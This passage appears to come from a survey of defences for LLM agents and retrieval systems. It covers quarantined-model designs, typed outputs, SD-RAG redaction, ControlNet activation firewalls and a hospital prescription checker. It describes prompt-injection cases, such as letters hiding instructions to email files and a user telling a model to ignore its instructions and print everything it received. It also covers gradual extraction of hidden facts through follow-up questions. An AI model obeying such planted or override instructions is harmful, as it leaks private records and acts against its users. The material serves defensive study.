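The Sanitizer can remove only the attacks it recognises. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) assumes that some attacks will fool the model. It proposes designing applications so that untrusted text cannot trigger a harmful action once a model has read it.

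One of their designs is a stricter version of the pair of LLMs in Darapaneni and colleagues' simulation. The quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text. The privileged model, which calls the tools, does not receive even a summary of it. To book Mrs Hall's appointment, the privileged model prompts the quarantined model to find a suitable time in her letters. The application stores the answer under a name such as TIME. The privileged model then calls the calendar to book an appointment at TIME, and an ordinary program fills in the actual value. Only the quarantined model reads the instruction to email the file, and it has no tool for sending email.

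The hidden instruction can still change the value of TIME. The design is also inflexible, because the privileged model cannot respond to what it cannot read. If Mrs Hall's letter asks for a phone call instead of a meeting, the agent will book a meeting anyway, unless its plan allowed for a call.

An agent can also commit to a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. If the user asks it to email today's schedule to a manager, an instruction hidden in the calendar cannot add a second recipient, but it can change the body of the email. *Twin Agent* (2026) points out that designs with a fixed plan are less suitable for long tasks such as software engineering, where the agent has to revise its approach as results come in. *ARGUS* (2026) calls a task "context-dependent" if the correct next action depends on what the agent reads during the task. Handling complaints is often context-dependent,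 since the customer's letter determines whether the bank should pay a refund, investigate or refer the customer elsewhere.

### Accepting only values in a fixed format

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025), the quarantined model can send the privileged one whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list, but no free text. In the booking example, it could report that Mrs Hall prefers a phone call by choosing "phone" from a list of two options. The design also limits how many values it can send, because a long series of numbers could encode a message. No injection succeeded in the paper's tests with shopping, calendar and bug-fixing agents.

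*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) quantifies the influence an attacker still has. If a model sorts an email into one of n categories, the attacker controls at most log₂ n bits of information. With eight categories of complaint, that is three bits, enough to put a complaint in the wrong category but not to write an instruction.

Separating the models can leave task completion largely unchanged. *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives each tool call to a separate worker model and returns only values that match an agreed structure to the main agent. On AgentDojo, this separation alone cut the attack success rate to 2.19%, and further checks cut it to 0.78%. When there was no attack, the full system completed 64% of tasks, about the same as an undefended agent. Shorter prompts may have helped, since Wen and colleagues also found that undefended agents do much worse on long tasks than on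 short ones.

The system in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) reduced task completion much more. It has an LLM specify what data to expect from a tool, in what format and within what limits, such as an age between 0 and 120. After the tool runs, the LLM extracts only the data that fits. When a task needs a long text, such as an email to summarise, the system gives the text to the model and removes any passage that causes the model to try to call a tool. With both steps, the strongest of three standard attacks succeeded at most 0.5% of the time. But without an attack, completed tasks fell from 62% to 48% with one model and from 84% to 45% with another. Yu and colleagues attribute this to mistakes the LLM makes during the extra processing.

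Requiring a fixed format does not block a false value that fits the format. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send a payment to a doctor, and a document lists the attacker's email address as the doctor's. The address has the correct format, so it passes. Jacob and colleagues explicitly exclude false data from the attacks they try to prevent.

Checking where a value came from can stop some of these attacks. *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) accepts an address if the user named it or a tool returned it in a dedicated field, such as the sender of an email. If the address appears only in free text, the system normally refuses it, although a second model can allow it when the user's task clearly implies that recipient. In tests with three models, AgentDojo's standard attack never redirected an action, and the system added less than half a second per task. The system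 does not stop false content from going to a legitimate recipient. Its main guarantee also assumes that attackers write only free text, but anyone who emails a bank from their own address also fills in the sender field.

### Removing text after use

An agent normally keeps every tool result in its context, the text it rereads before each step. In tasks with four rounds of tool calls, Wen and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 61% of the time when the injection arrived in the first round, 15% in the second, 6% in the third and 0% in the fourth. They conclude that an early injection has more chances to work because the model keeps rereading it.

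Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore suggest removing text from the model's context once it is no longer needed, which they call context minimisation. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add an instruction to give a large discount. The model turns the request into a database search, and the application deletes the customer's message before the model writes the quote. The instruction can still affect the search, because the model has to read the message to write the search.

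Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the same idea to a chatbot that collects a patient's symptoms, consults a database or a doctor, and explains the diagnosis. If the application deletes the patient's messages before the model writes the explanation, an instruction in those messages can still survive in the model's summary of the symptoms. The application can delete the summary too, but then the model cannot respond to anything the patient said. A form with fixed fields avoids this choice if the symptoms fit the form. The researchers compare these options by argument and do not measure attack success rates.

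### Complaints and clinical letters

Complaints and clinical letters are difficult for all these designs because the important information is often in free text written by an outsider. The choice of design depends on what the agent has to do with the text.

| Task | Suitable design | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sort complaints by subject and urgency | A quarantined model chooses from fixed lists | A hidden instruction makes an urgent complaint look routine |
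| Book an appointment requested in a letter | The date has a fixed format, and the contact details come from the customer record | The date is valid but wrong |
| Summarise a letter for a doctor | A quarantined model without tools writes a summary, which the application shows as plain text | The summary is false or leaves something out |
| Decide on a complaint and pay a refund | A quarantined model extracts facts, and an employee makes the decision | The employee approves it without reading the letter |

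Fixed formats suit sorting and booking best. They are riskier for clinical facts, where a qualification can matter as much as the fact. A letter might report no known allergies but add that the patient's mother remembers a rash after penicillin. A yes-or-no field for allergies loses this information even without an attack. The field should at least have an "unclear" option that sends the letter to a person.

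In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026), the quarantined model normally returns only numbers, dates, yes-or-no values or choices from a list. If the agent cannot complete a task this way, it can request a text answer, but a person has to approve it first. The reviewer sees the question, the original text and the proposed answer, and can also edit or reject the answer.

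This would suit a complaints team handling a few dozen letters a day. With thousands, the approvals would take up much of the time the agent was meant to save. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. Omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch. Reviewers can check a statement in a summary against the letter, but they have to read the whole letter to notice that the penicillin rash is missing.

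## Cutting retrieved text to what the question needs: SD-RAG and ControlNet

An application that cuts retrieved text to protect the people it describes faces a conflict between privacy and accuracy. For example, a summary that omits a patient's penicillin rash reveals less about the patient, but it is also wrong. SD-RAG, a research system from January 2026, removes confidential details from retrieved chunks according to written rules. ControlNet, published in April 2025, tries to detect questions that a user should not be asking and does not edit the text.

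### The least exposure that still gives a useful answer

Let q be the user's question and F a set of fragments from the document store. The application should choose F so as to

minimise exposure(F) subject to usefulness(q, F) ≥ t

Exposure is the harm that a recipient could do with F. Usefulness is how well the model can answer q from F, and t is the lowest acceptable usefulness. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) defines the problem for prompts in almost the same way, as maximizing privacy while keeping usefulness above a minimum. Setting a minimum also fits the GDPR's requirement that data be adequate.

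An application has to estimate both quantities. It could be certain that F is sufficient only if it already knew the right answer. Overestimating usefulness makes it cut necessary text, so the model gives a wrong answer or none, while underestimating usefulness makes it add more text than the question needs.

Exposure is no easier to estimate. A program can count tokens, but ten tokens that name a diagnosis may do more harm than 2,000 from a job description. The harm also depends on what the recipient already knows. "The only surgeon on leave in March" identifies someone to every colleague in the department, but a program that looks for names and account numbers would not flag it.

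Even with perfect estimates, there would be too many options to compare. There are more than two million ways to choose five chunks from a file of 50. Applications therefore make a series of separate cuts, none of which guarantees the best F.

### Permission and purpose checks before the search

Suppose an HR adviser at Mrs Hall's bank asks how much notice an employee, Mr Lang, has to give. His personnel file is 20,000 tokens long and contains his contract, salary reviews, appraisals and sick notes. The application should first check whether the adviser may read Mr Lang's file at all, and then determine which parts are relevant to a question about contract terms, which would exclude the sick notes.

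The usual method is to label each chunk with the roles that may read it and the type of document it came from, then search only the chunks with suitable labels. *A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications* (Özgür and Uygun, 2024) proposes a design of this kind with job roles and NATO clearance levels, but does not test it.

Many applications instead search everything and then discard the chunks that the user isn't allowed to read. The documentation of OpenFGA, an open-source program for managing permissions, calls this the most common approach. Darapaneni and colleagues rate it "insufficient alone", because the store has already returned the forbidden chunk and only one filter keeps it from the model. Natanzi and Tang also want permissions checked before the vector search whenever possible, so that a forbidden document cannot influence the results.

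A late check can also make answers worse. If the application needs k chunks, it can fetch a larger pool of αk and filter that. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) shows that too few remain when the hidden share of the pool exceeds 1 − 1/α. With k = 5 and α = 4, the application fetches 20 chunks and has too few left if more than 15 are forbidden. This could easily happen to a junior adviser whose question resembles text in the executives' files. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) describes the same problem in terms of rank. If the fifth permitted chunk ranks 60th, the application has to fetch at least 60 chunks to find it, and that number is not known in advance.

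*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) measured the effect of an early check on a personal assistant that remembers conversations with different people. Each memory carried a list of the people who were present, and the assistant could use it only if everyone now in the conversation was on that list. Over 10,000 synthetic histories, the check kept forbidden memories out of all 200,000 prompts. Without it, 82% of prompts contained forbidden memories, and the search found fewer of the relevant permitted ones because forbidden memories took up places among the top five results.

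The effect can be just as large in business systems. In *Securing the Agent* (2026), when the search had no permission checks, 98% to 100% of attempts leaked data between organisations that shared a system. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies on protecting RAG systems, cites a test in which permission rules inside the database reduced such leaks from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries.

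These checks depend on correct labels. In one of the survey's own experiments, 12.5% of the labels were missing and the system treated unlabelled documents as open to everyone. The models copied protected text word for word in 9.4% to 12.5% of cases. A bank should therefore treat an unlabelled document as closed. Labels can also be out of date, since a policy change may require relabelling every chunk. A second check after the search, against the current permission register, catches some of these errors. Darapaneni and colleagues use both checks in their main example, and keep the most sensitive documents in a separate part of the store.

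### From 20,000 tokens to 120

Permission checks limit which documents the search can cover. The adviser is entitled to read Mr Lang's contract, but most of it has nothing to do with notice. The methods in this section reduce how much permitted text reaches the model.

| Text passed to the model | Tokens | Share of the file |
|---|---|---|
| The whole personnel file | 20,000 | 100% |
| Five chunks of 400 tokens | 2,000 | 10% |
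| The best two chunks after reranking | 800 | 4% |
| The sentences about notice | 120 | 0.6% |

Smaller chunks would reduce exposure at the second stage, since five chunks of 100 tokens make up only 2.5% of the file. But the file would then be split into 200 chunks instead of 50, creating about four times as many boundaries where a rule could be separated from its exception.

The application can also pass on fewer chunks, provided the most relevant ones are ranked first. A reranker is a model that reads the question together with each candidate chunk and scores the pair. This is slower than comparing vectors but usually more accurate, because a chunk's vector is computed before the question is asked. A simpler method is to drop every chunk whose vector is more than a set distance from the question's. Liu and colleagues report a study in which a distance limit reduced copying from the source,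 but the answers' overlap with reference answers fell from 0.39 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1.

When a supplier says reranking protects data, buyers should ask what it has measured. The survey found 40 studies that used reranking or a distance limit, and their main measurements fell into five categories. Some concerned leaks, and others false documents planted in the store.

In the last row of the table, a program copies only the sentences relevant to the question. Copying is safer than summarising here because ordinary code can verify that every extracted sentence appears in the source. This check detects invented text but not missing sentences.

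This matters for Mr Lang's contract, where one chunk ends with the rule that he must give three months' notice. The next chunk covers secondments, which are temporary postings to another company. It includes a rule that one month's notice is enough during a secondment, but most of it is about travel and housing costs, so its vector is far from the question's. Mr Lang is on secondment, but the search returns the first chunk and not the second. The extract therefore contains the three-month rule without the exception, and the adviser gives him the wrong answer.

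This extract would probably pass an automatic test of usefulness, since it contains a clear answer in the words of the contract. A reviewer who saw only those 120 tokens would probably approve it too.

One remedy is to fetch the neighbours of each chunk before extracting. Five chunks with a neighbour on either side come to at most 15 chunks, or 6,000 tokens. If the extraction program then finds the exception, the extract might grow from 120 tokens to 150, or 0.75% of the file. But the extraction program reads up to 30% of the file. If it runs on the bank's own machines, the outside provider receives less than 1%. If the outside provider hosts both the extraction program and the answering model, it receives up to 30% and the extraction step protects very little.

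### Redaction and pseudonyms

The final cut replaces details within a sentence. Redaction replaces "Daniel Lang" with a placeholder such as "[name]". A pseudonym replaces it with "Employee A" throughout, and the application puts the real name back into the answer. Pseudonyms are better if a text mentions several people, because the answer cannot show who reported whom if everyone is "[name]". But they make it easier to connect facts about one person, and colleagues could easily identify "Employee A, head of treasury, on secondment in Oslo".

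Redacting names before the search, rather than after it, can make relevant passages harder to find, because a search for Mr Lang's contract can no longer match his name. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which anonymisation reduced recall, the share of relevant passages that the search finds, by up to 35%. They also report that some personal data still leaked after anonymisation, at rates of 0.17 on a medical dataset and 0.33 on a collection of company emails.

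### How many personal details a prompt can lose

Zhou and colleagues measured how much personal detail can be removed from prompts before the answers get worse. They used 533 prompts containing personal details, 315 of them real conversations with chatbots and 218 medical or legal exam questions. A program could keep each detail, make it more general ("a city in the U.S." for New York) or remove it.

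The program first tested each detail separately and marked those that it could neither generalise nor remove without spoiling the answer. It then tried the most heavily redacted version that kept the marked details. If that version failed, it made one detail more specific and tried again, working from the most private versions towards the least private until one passed. For exam questions, a version passed if the model answered correctly five times in a row. For conversations, it passed if GPT-4o judged the answer to be as good as the answer to the original prompt.

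| Model that answers | Details kept in conversations | Details kept in exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.6% | 1.0% |
| Mistral Small (24 billion parameters) | 12.2% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 18.1% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | 69.7% | 56.2% |

With GPT-5, the program removed 85.7% of the details in conversations and generalised 8.6%. Removal protected people better than generalisation. Two other models tried to guess the original details from the shortened prompts and recovered 3% to 8% of the removed details and 6% to 15% of the generalised ones, depending on the dataset.

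Larger models generally needed fewer details. This complicates the German authorities' suggestion to use a smaller model because it may have memorised less personal data. The smallest model in the study would have needed most of the details in the prompt. However, a bank can run such a model on its own machines, where the extra details are less exposed. The 7-billion-parameter model may be a reasonable compromise, since it needed less than a fifth of the details and is also small enough for many organisations to run.

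A bank should not expect to remove 94% of the personal data in its own prompts. The percentages count detected details such as names, places and occupations, not words. Zhou and colleagues also excluded hard questions by using only exam questions that all nine of their models had answered correctly five times with the full text. They warn that some test questions may have been in the models' training data. Most importantly, the answer to a question about a personnel file is often a personal detail itself, such as Mr Lang's notice period, and removing it would make the question impossible to answer.

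The method also cannot run in a live system meant to hide details from an outside provider. For conversations, it sends the original prompt to the answering model to get an answer for comparison, so the provider receives every detail. It can be slow too, because ten details with three options each give 59,049 combinations, although the program usually has to try only some of them.

A live system has to predict what the model will need. Zhou and colleagues asked each of the nine models to do this in one step, and compared the results with the best versions the search had found for GPT-5. The models mostly kept too much, and tended to generalise details they could have removed, even when the instructions said that removal protected privacy better. An application that asks an LLM to cut a prompt "to what is necessary" will therefore probably reveal more than it has to, and may still cut something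 the answer needs.

### SD-RAG: written rules and a separate redacting model

The review *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that ordinary permission rules do little to control what a model does with a text after receiving it. Adding a rule to the prompt, such as "do not reveal patients' names", is also a weak control because the names are in the same prompt.

Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *SD-RAG*, move the rules to an earlier stage. They start from the principle that if an untrusted user will see a model's output, the prompt must not combine unfiltered private data with that user's unfiltered question. Their system works as follows:

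1. Staff write disclosure rules in ordinary language, such as "hide the names of patients".
2. When the documents are loaded, a program turns each rule into a vector and attaches the rule to a fixed number of the most similar chunks.
3. When a question arrives, the search returns the relevant chunks, and the application collects the rules attached to them. It ranks these rules and keeps the highest-ranked ones.
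4. A redacting model receives the chunks and the rules, but not the question. It removes or rewrites whatever the rules forbid.
5. The answering model receives the redacted text and the question.

An instruction typed by the user cannot reach the redacting model, and if the redaction has worked, the answering model has no forbidden details to reveal. The system redacts at question time instead of once in advance, so it doesn't redact chunks that nobody asks for, and staff can change a rule without redacting the whole store again. Some rules, moreover, apply only to a combination of chunks. For example, a ward number and an admission date may each be harmless, but together they could identify a patient.

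Al Masoud and colleagues compare two ways of redacting. In the first, the model lists the forbidden passages and the program replaces them with placeholders. In the second, the model rephrases the text to obey the rules while keeping its general meaning.

The researchers found no suitable test data, so they had Gemini 2.5 Flash write short articles containing several kinds of sensitive information, along with questions that a model could answer without revealing any of it. They checked the results by hand. The collection has 120 rules and 20 articles, which total about 13,600 tokens, fewer than Mr Lang's personnel file.

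The privacy score is the share of relevant rules that an answer obeys. An answer that should hide both the patient's name and the doctor's name but reveals the doctor's scores 0.5. The completeness score measures how closely the facts in an answer match those in a reference answer that reveals nothing sensitive. The table gives averages for two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama-3 8B. In the attacks, the user told the model to ignore its instructions and print all the text it had received.

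| Method | Privacy without attack | Privacy under attack | Completeness without attack | Completeness under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, text and question in one prompt | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Separate redaction by rephrasing | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Separate redaction with placeholders | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Placeholders protected the data best, and under attack they raised the privacy score by 58 percentage points over the single prompt. Even without an attack, answers broke about 17% of the relevant rules, which would be far too many for a hospital that must hide patients' names. Larger models might do better, but Al Masoud and colleagues lacked the computing resources to test them. The test also counts a rule as broken only if certain words appear in the answer, such as the doctor's name, so it would miss a description that identifies the doctor without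 naming them.

The loss of usefulness is harder to judge because the completeness score barely distinguishes an answer from a printout of the source. Under attack, the models mostly stopped answering the question and printed the whole text, which still scored 0.58. Proper answers based on text with placeholders scored only 0.60. The score is therefore weak evidence of whether the answers were good enough for a doctor or a bank adviser.

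Some of the failures may occur when the system chooses rules, because the redacting model can't apply a rule it hasn't received. The system finds rules by similarity, as it does chunks. Al Masoud and colleagues tested five ways of ranking the rules, and with all five, keeping more rules made it less likely that a necessary one was missing. The best ranking gave more weight to chunks that resembled the question, so a cleverly worded question might push an inconvenient rule down the list. A hospital could avoid this problem for its most important rules by applying them to every document of a certain type, regardless of similarity.

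The largest remaining weakness is the redacting model, an LLM that reads stored text. Al Masoud and colleagues assume that nobody has planted instructions in the documents, but acknowledge that a hostile chunk could disable the rules. The assumption may be reasonable for a small organisation's own procedures, but not for letters from the public. If the letter in Mrs Hall's file contained an instruction to leave everything unchanged, the redacting model could follow it and pass her full file to the answering model.

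SD-RAG also removes only what the rules forbid. It could hardly remove text that is permitted but irrelevant, because the redacting model does not receive the question. A program that extracts relevant sentences needs the question as input, so a user can try to manipulate the program. An application could redact the text first and then extract the relevant sentences. The extraction program could then reveal only redacted text, but the application would need at least three model calls for each answer.

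### Facts that leak over several questions

Redacted answers can reveal facts when combined with what the user already knows. In an example from Al Masoud and colleagues, a police database hides the names of people who committed minor offences. A user asks what offence John Doe committed, and the system replies that a man did not pay for his parking space. The answer omits the name, but a user who knows that the database contains only one John Doe can infer that he is the man, because the search used his name.

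Users can also extract protected facts by asking follow-up questions. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that removed any sequence of eight words copied from a protected document, which prevented all longer copying. An attacker questioning Qwen3-8B still learned 3.3% of the hidden facts after one question and 48.3% after three, adapting each follow-up to the previous answers.

The formula should therefore measure exposure over a series of questions. If a user receives sets of fragments F₁, F₂ and F₃ in response to three questions, the relevant quantity is exposure(F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ F₃), which can be high even if each set is harmless alone. To control this combined exposure, an application would have to record what each user has received, and this record would itself contain confidential information.

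### ControlNet: detecting unsuitable questions inside the model

*CONTROLNET* (Yao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a firewall that examines an LLM's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes a prompt. Similar prompts tend to produce similar activations. ControlNet records the activations for a sample of legitimate questions from each role, then adds up the squared differences between these and a new question's activations. If the total is too large, it treats the question as hostile or unauthorised.

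In one example, a hospital doctor asks for the hospital's 2024 revenue. The question contains no suspicious words and would be normal from an accountant, but it is unlike a doctor's usual questions. ControlNet can also correct the model's activations to steer it away from a forbidden answer. Both functions need access to the model's internals, so a hospital that uses a model through an outside provider's ordinary interface could not install them.

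Yao and colleagues tested three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They used public collections of general and financial questions for four types of attack, including planted documents and attempts to extract private data. To test unauthorised access, they worked with local hospitals to build a dataset with four roles: medical staff, accountants, logistics administrators and human resources managers. Each role has 5,000 questions and answers with matching passages.

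The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that the detector scores a random bad request higher than a random legitimate one. It averaged 0.974 across all tests. For unauthorised access it was about 0.91, but the detector classified only 67% to 72% of requests correctly. Unlike AUROC, accuracy also depends on the score threshold. Yao and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the roles having similar texts. For example, a doctor and an accountant may both ask about the same operation, one to treat the patient and the other to bill for it.

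When attackers replaced five words with synonyms, the detector's AUROC fell by more than 0.1 for attempts to extract private data and by at most about 0.05 for the other attacks. The corrections had a modest effect on ordinary answers. On financial questions, a measure of how much of the reference answer the model reproduced fell from 0.88 to 0.79.

ControlNet can separate topics but not individual words or fields. It might keep an accountant away from clinical questions, but it was not designed to reveal a patient's date of admission while hiding the diagnosis. *PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on this harder task by giving each of the four hospital roles four levels of permission for particular data fields. The study also scored how well the answers reproduced the permitted facts, from 0 to 1.

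| Method | Answers that leaked, Llama 3.1 8B | Answers that leaked, Qwen2.5 7B | Permitted facts, Llama / Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 96.8% | 97.0% | 0.85 / 0.77 |
| Permission rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 42.2% | 0.83 / 0.54 |
| ControlNet | 1.0% | 17.7% | 0.62 / 0.62 |
| PERMIT | 0.0% | 2.5% | 0.83 / 0.80 |

ControlNet leaked little with the Llama model, but it also suppressed many facts that the user was allowed to see. PERMIT, which also adjusts activations, leaked less and suppressed fewer permitted facts, although its developers ran the comparison and trained it for these permission levels. When users pretended to be administrators, PERMIT's leakage with the Llama model rose to 1.0%, compared with 7.8% for ControlNet.

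Unlike these methods, a permission check in the database compares the user's role with the label on a document, so the wording of the question has no effect on the result. If the label is correct, an unauthorised user will be refused however many times they try. A learned detector makes a new estimate for every question, so a user who keeps rephrasing may eventually get through. If it caught 95% of unauthorised requests and its errors were independent, someone who tried five versions would have a 23% chance of getting at least one through. ControlNet also makes its decision after the model has begun to process the retrieved passages, whereas a check before the search keeps forbidden passages out of the model.

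Learned filters are attractive because an organisation can describe roles in ordinary language and change them easily. *ARBITER* (2025) tested such a filter, based on an LLM, which made the right decision 85% of the time, compared with 91% for a traditional fixed filter. Its developers consider the flexibility worth the lower accuracy. That may be true for an internal helpdesk, but the extra errors are hard to justify for medical records if the hospital already knows who may read them.

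Sun and colleagues say that PERMIT should strengthen existing access controls, not replace them, and that it offers no formal guarantee. ControlNet would suit the same supporting role. A hospital could run it on questions that have already passed the permission check and alert a supervisor if a billing clerk's questions begin to look like a doctor's. Some alerts would be false alarms about a clerk who had just taken on new duties, so the hospital would need to update the sample of legitimate questions whenever people's jobs changed.

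## A hospital prescription checker that reads only package inserts

A permission check in a database gives the same result however a user words the question. A hospital can choose the text for a prompt just as consistently if each item the model has to read about has a code. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that has no vector store. It looks up each drug by its code and gives the model parts of the drug's package insert, the manufacturer's official document on uses, doses and warnings.

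### From a drug code to advice

Pharmacists at a large Chinese teaching hospital review a sample of past outpatient prescriptions for mistakes, so that doctors can learn from them. The checker does a first pass:

1. A program reads the drug codes on a prescription and looks for each one in a database of 583 entries.
2. If a code matches, the program takes five fields from the entry: indications (the illnesses the drug treats), dosage, contraindications (conditions that rule the drug out), interactions with other drugs, and precautions for special groups of patients. If no code matches, it flags the drug for manual review.
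3. The program adds these fields to a prompt that also contains review rules, nine points to check, an output format and a statement that the model only advises.
4. Qwen3-14B, an open model on the hospital's own server, writes a description of each problem, the evidence for it and a recommended action. It always picks the most probable next token.
5. A pharmacist accepts, revises or dismisses each warning, and can add problems that the model missed.

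Liu and colleagues used package inserts because Chinese rules make them the legally binding reference. Commercial reference works such as Micromedex and UpToDate have more detail on uses and doses, but they need a licence and an outside connection. The researchers ruled out outside connections because prescriptions contain legally protected diagnoses and drug histories. They also wanted a system that a hospital with few IT staff could maintain.

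The study applied data minimisation by keeping only the patient's age and sex, the diagnosis, and the drug, dose, route and frequency. It also used only five fields of the package insert, but this mainly keeps the prompt short, since an insert contains no personal data.

### What each kind of retrieval gets wrong

Similarity search confuses documents with nearly the same wording, like the two years' fee schedules in the mortgage example. *Beyond Similarity Search* (Amin, 2026) tested this on 508,714 chunks of US company filings. On five questions that a single document could answer, each asked three times, vector search passed 3 of 15 attempts, while a system that first identified the company by its official number passed all 15. The vectors did not reliably show which company a warning about supply problems belonged to.

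Drug information has the same problem. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) gives the example of three trials of one cancer drug, described in almost the same words but with different results. In its small test, vector search ranked the right one of four such near-copies first 20% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

An approved document store does not prevent these mistakes. *Semantic Search of FDA Guidance Documents Using Generative AI* (Proestel, Jeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and IBM used to search 711 of the agency's own guidance documents. The system cited the right document 89.2% of the time. Of the 15 lowest-rated answers, four came from the wrong document and four from the wrong section of the right one.

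Exact matching makes other mistakes, which usually start with the code.

| Problem with the code | What the lookup returns | How staff might notice |
|---|---|---|
| The database has no entry for it | Nothing | The system flags the drug |
| Someone selected the wrong drug | A correct insert for the wrong drug | The diagnosis may not fit the indications |
| The code has changed | Nothing, or another drug's insert if someone reused the old code | Flags increase, but only in the first case |
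| One code covers several forms of a drug | Perhaps the insert for tablets when the patient has eye drops | A query finds codes with more than one route |

Wrong codes seem to be rare. Lester, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Potential Medication Selection Errors During Outpatient Pharmacy Processing of Electronic Prescriptions*, compared 527,009 prescriptions with a US mail-order pharmacy's dispensing records. The codes differed in 550 cases, mostly in details such as pack size, but in three cases the pharmacy had selected a different drug. In one, the prescription was for venlafaxine, an antidepressant, and the pharmacy's record showed levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone. A lookup based on that record would return an accurate insert for the wrong drug. The model might still raise a warning, because levothyroxine is not a treatment for depression, but it would not have that clue if the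 wrong drug treated the same illness.

A changed drug code can cause errors that go unnoticed for years. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, a reminder told doctors to test the thyroid function of patients on amiodarone, a heart drug. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the reminder. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so the number of reminders fell too slowly to attract attention. Wright, Hickman and colleagues discovered the fault in February 2013, when one of them happened to demonstrate the system. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (2016), they estimate that 9,774 reminders had failed to appear.

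The Chinese checker should handle this better because it reports unmatched codes. But the study didn't test this feature, since all 213 prescriptions had matching codes.

Codes can also be too broad. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe nine cases in which software mishandled the way patients take a drug. Varenicline tablets help people stop smoking, but a varenicline nasal spray, available since 2021, treats dry eyes. One organisation's software counted the spray as a stop-smoking treatment, so it stopped prompting doctors to offer help with quitting to smokers who used the spray.

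These errors are fairly easy to audit. Staff can list the hospital's drugs that have no entry and compare each of the 583 entries with the current insert. Correcting an entry affects only prescriptions that include that drug. Similarity search is harder to audit because staff can never test every wording of a question. However, exact matching needs an identifier, and a pharmacist who asks which blood pressure drugs are safe in pregnancy has no code to look up.

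### Two pharmacists and 213 prescriptions

Liu and colleagues drew a random sample of 213 prescriptions from October and November 2025. Two junior pharmacists, with one to two years' experience, each reviewed about half of them unaided and the other half with the checker, so each prescription was reviewed once each way, by different pharmacists. Two more experienced pharmacists, who did not see these results, judged 62 of the prescriptions inappropriate. In 51 of those 62, the drug did not suit the diagnosis.

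| | Pharmacist alone | Model with inserts alone | Pharmacist with the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, of 213 | 176 (82.6%) | 198 (93.0%) | 207 (97.2%) |
| Inappropriate prescriptions found, of 62 | 34 (55%) | 62 (100%) | 61 (98%) |
| False alarms, of 151 appropriate prescriptions | 9 (6.0%) | 15 (9.9%) | 5 (3.3%) |
| Average review time | 2.33 minutes | Not comparable | 1.12 minutes |

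The pharmacists missed almost half of the inappropriate prescriptions when they worked alone and only one when they used the checker. They missed that one because they dismissed the model's correct warning. They also dismissed 10 of the model's 15 false alarms and accepted the other five. The difference in false alarms between reviews with and without the checker could be due to chance.

The review times exclude the model's processing time, which was 15 to 30 seconds per prescription and came before the pharmacists began. The pharmacists may also have saved some time by looking less closely at prescriptions without a warning. This would have done no harm in this sample, because the model had flagged every inappropriate prescription, but it would be dangerous with a model that missed some. Liu and colleagues recommend regular audits of unflagged prescriptions.

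The sample contained no confirmed contraindication, no serious interaction and no error involving a special group of patients. The study therefore cannot show whether the checker detects these problems, which three of its five fields cover. Only 11 prescriptions had a dosage error and only five duplicated a treatment, so the results for those errors are uncertain too.

As with firewall alarms, the share of warnings that are correct depends on how common real problems are. About 80% of the model's warnings were correct in this sample, where 29% of prescriptions were inappropriate, but only about 35% would be correct if 5% of prescriptions were inappropriate.

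Liu and colleagues add that experienced pharmacists might benefit less, and that the database covers only some of the hospital's drugs. The model also receives each prescription without information about the patient's allergies, earlier medicines, or kidney and liver function. A dose within the insert's range can still be too high for someone with failing kidneys.

### How much the inserts contributed

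The researchers isolated the effect of the inserts on one outcome, hallucinations, by running the same model on the same 213 prescriptions with and without the insert text. Senior pharmacists checked the output for hallucinations, which the researchers defined as statements that contradict the insert or established clinical guidance. The model hallucinated on 42 prescriptions (19.7%) without the inserts and 10 (4.7%) with them. Without the inserts, it gave wrong dosing advice in 19 cases, invented interactions in 16 and stated false indications in seven.

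This is good evidence that the inserts made the model's statements more accurate, though the test favours them somewhat because the answers were judged partly against the insert. Eight of the 10 remaining errors concerned interactions, mostly in prescriptions with more than two drugs. The model apparently still guessed when it had to combine several inserts.

The study cannot show how much of the pharmacists' rise in detection from 55% to 98% came from the inserts, because no pharmacist worked with the plain model. No pharmacist received the matching insert text without the model's advice either. That comparison would have been useful, because automatic lookup alone saves time and might help a junior pharmacist remember relevant information. The study also did not test exact matching against similarity search, or inserts against a richer source.

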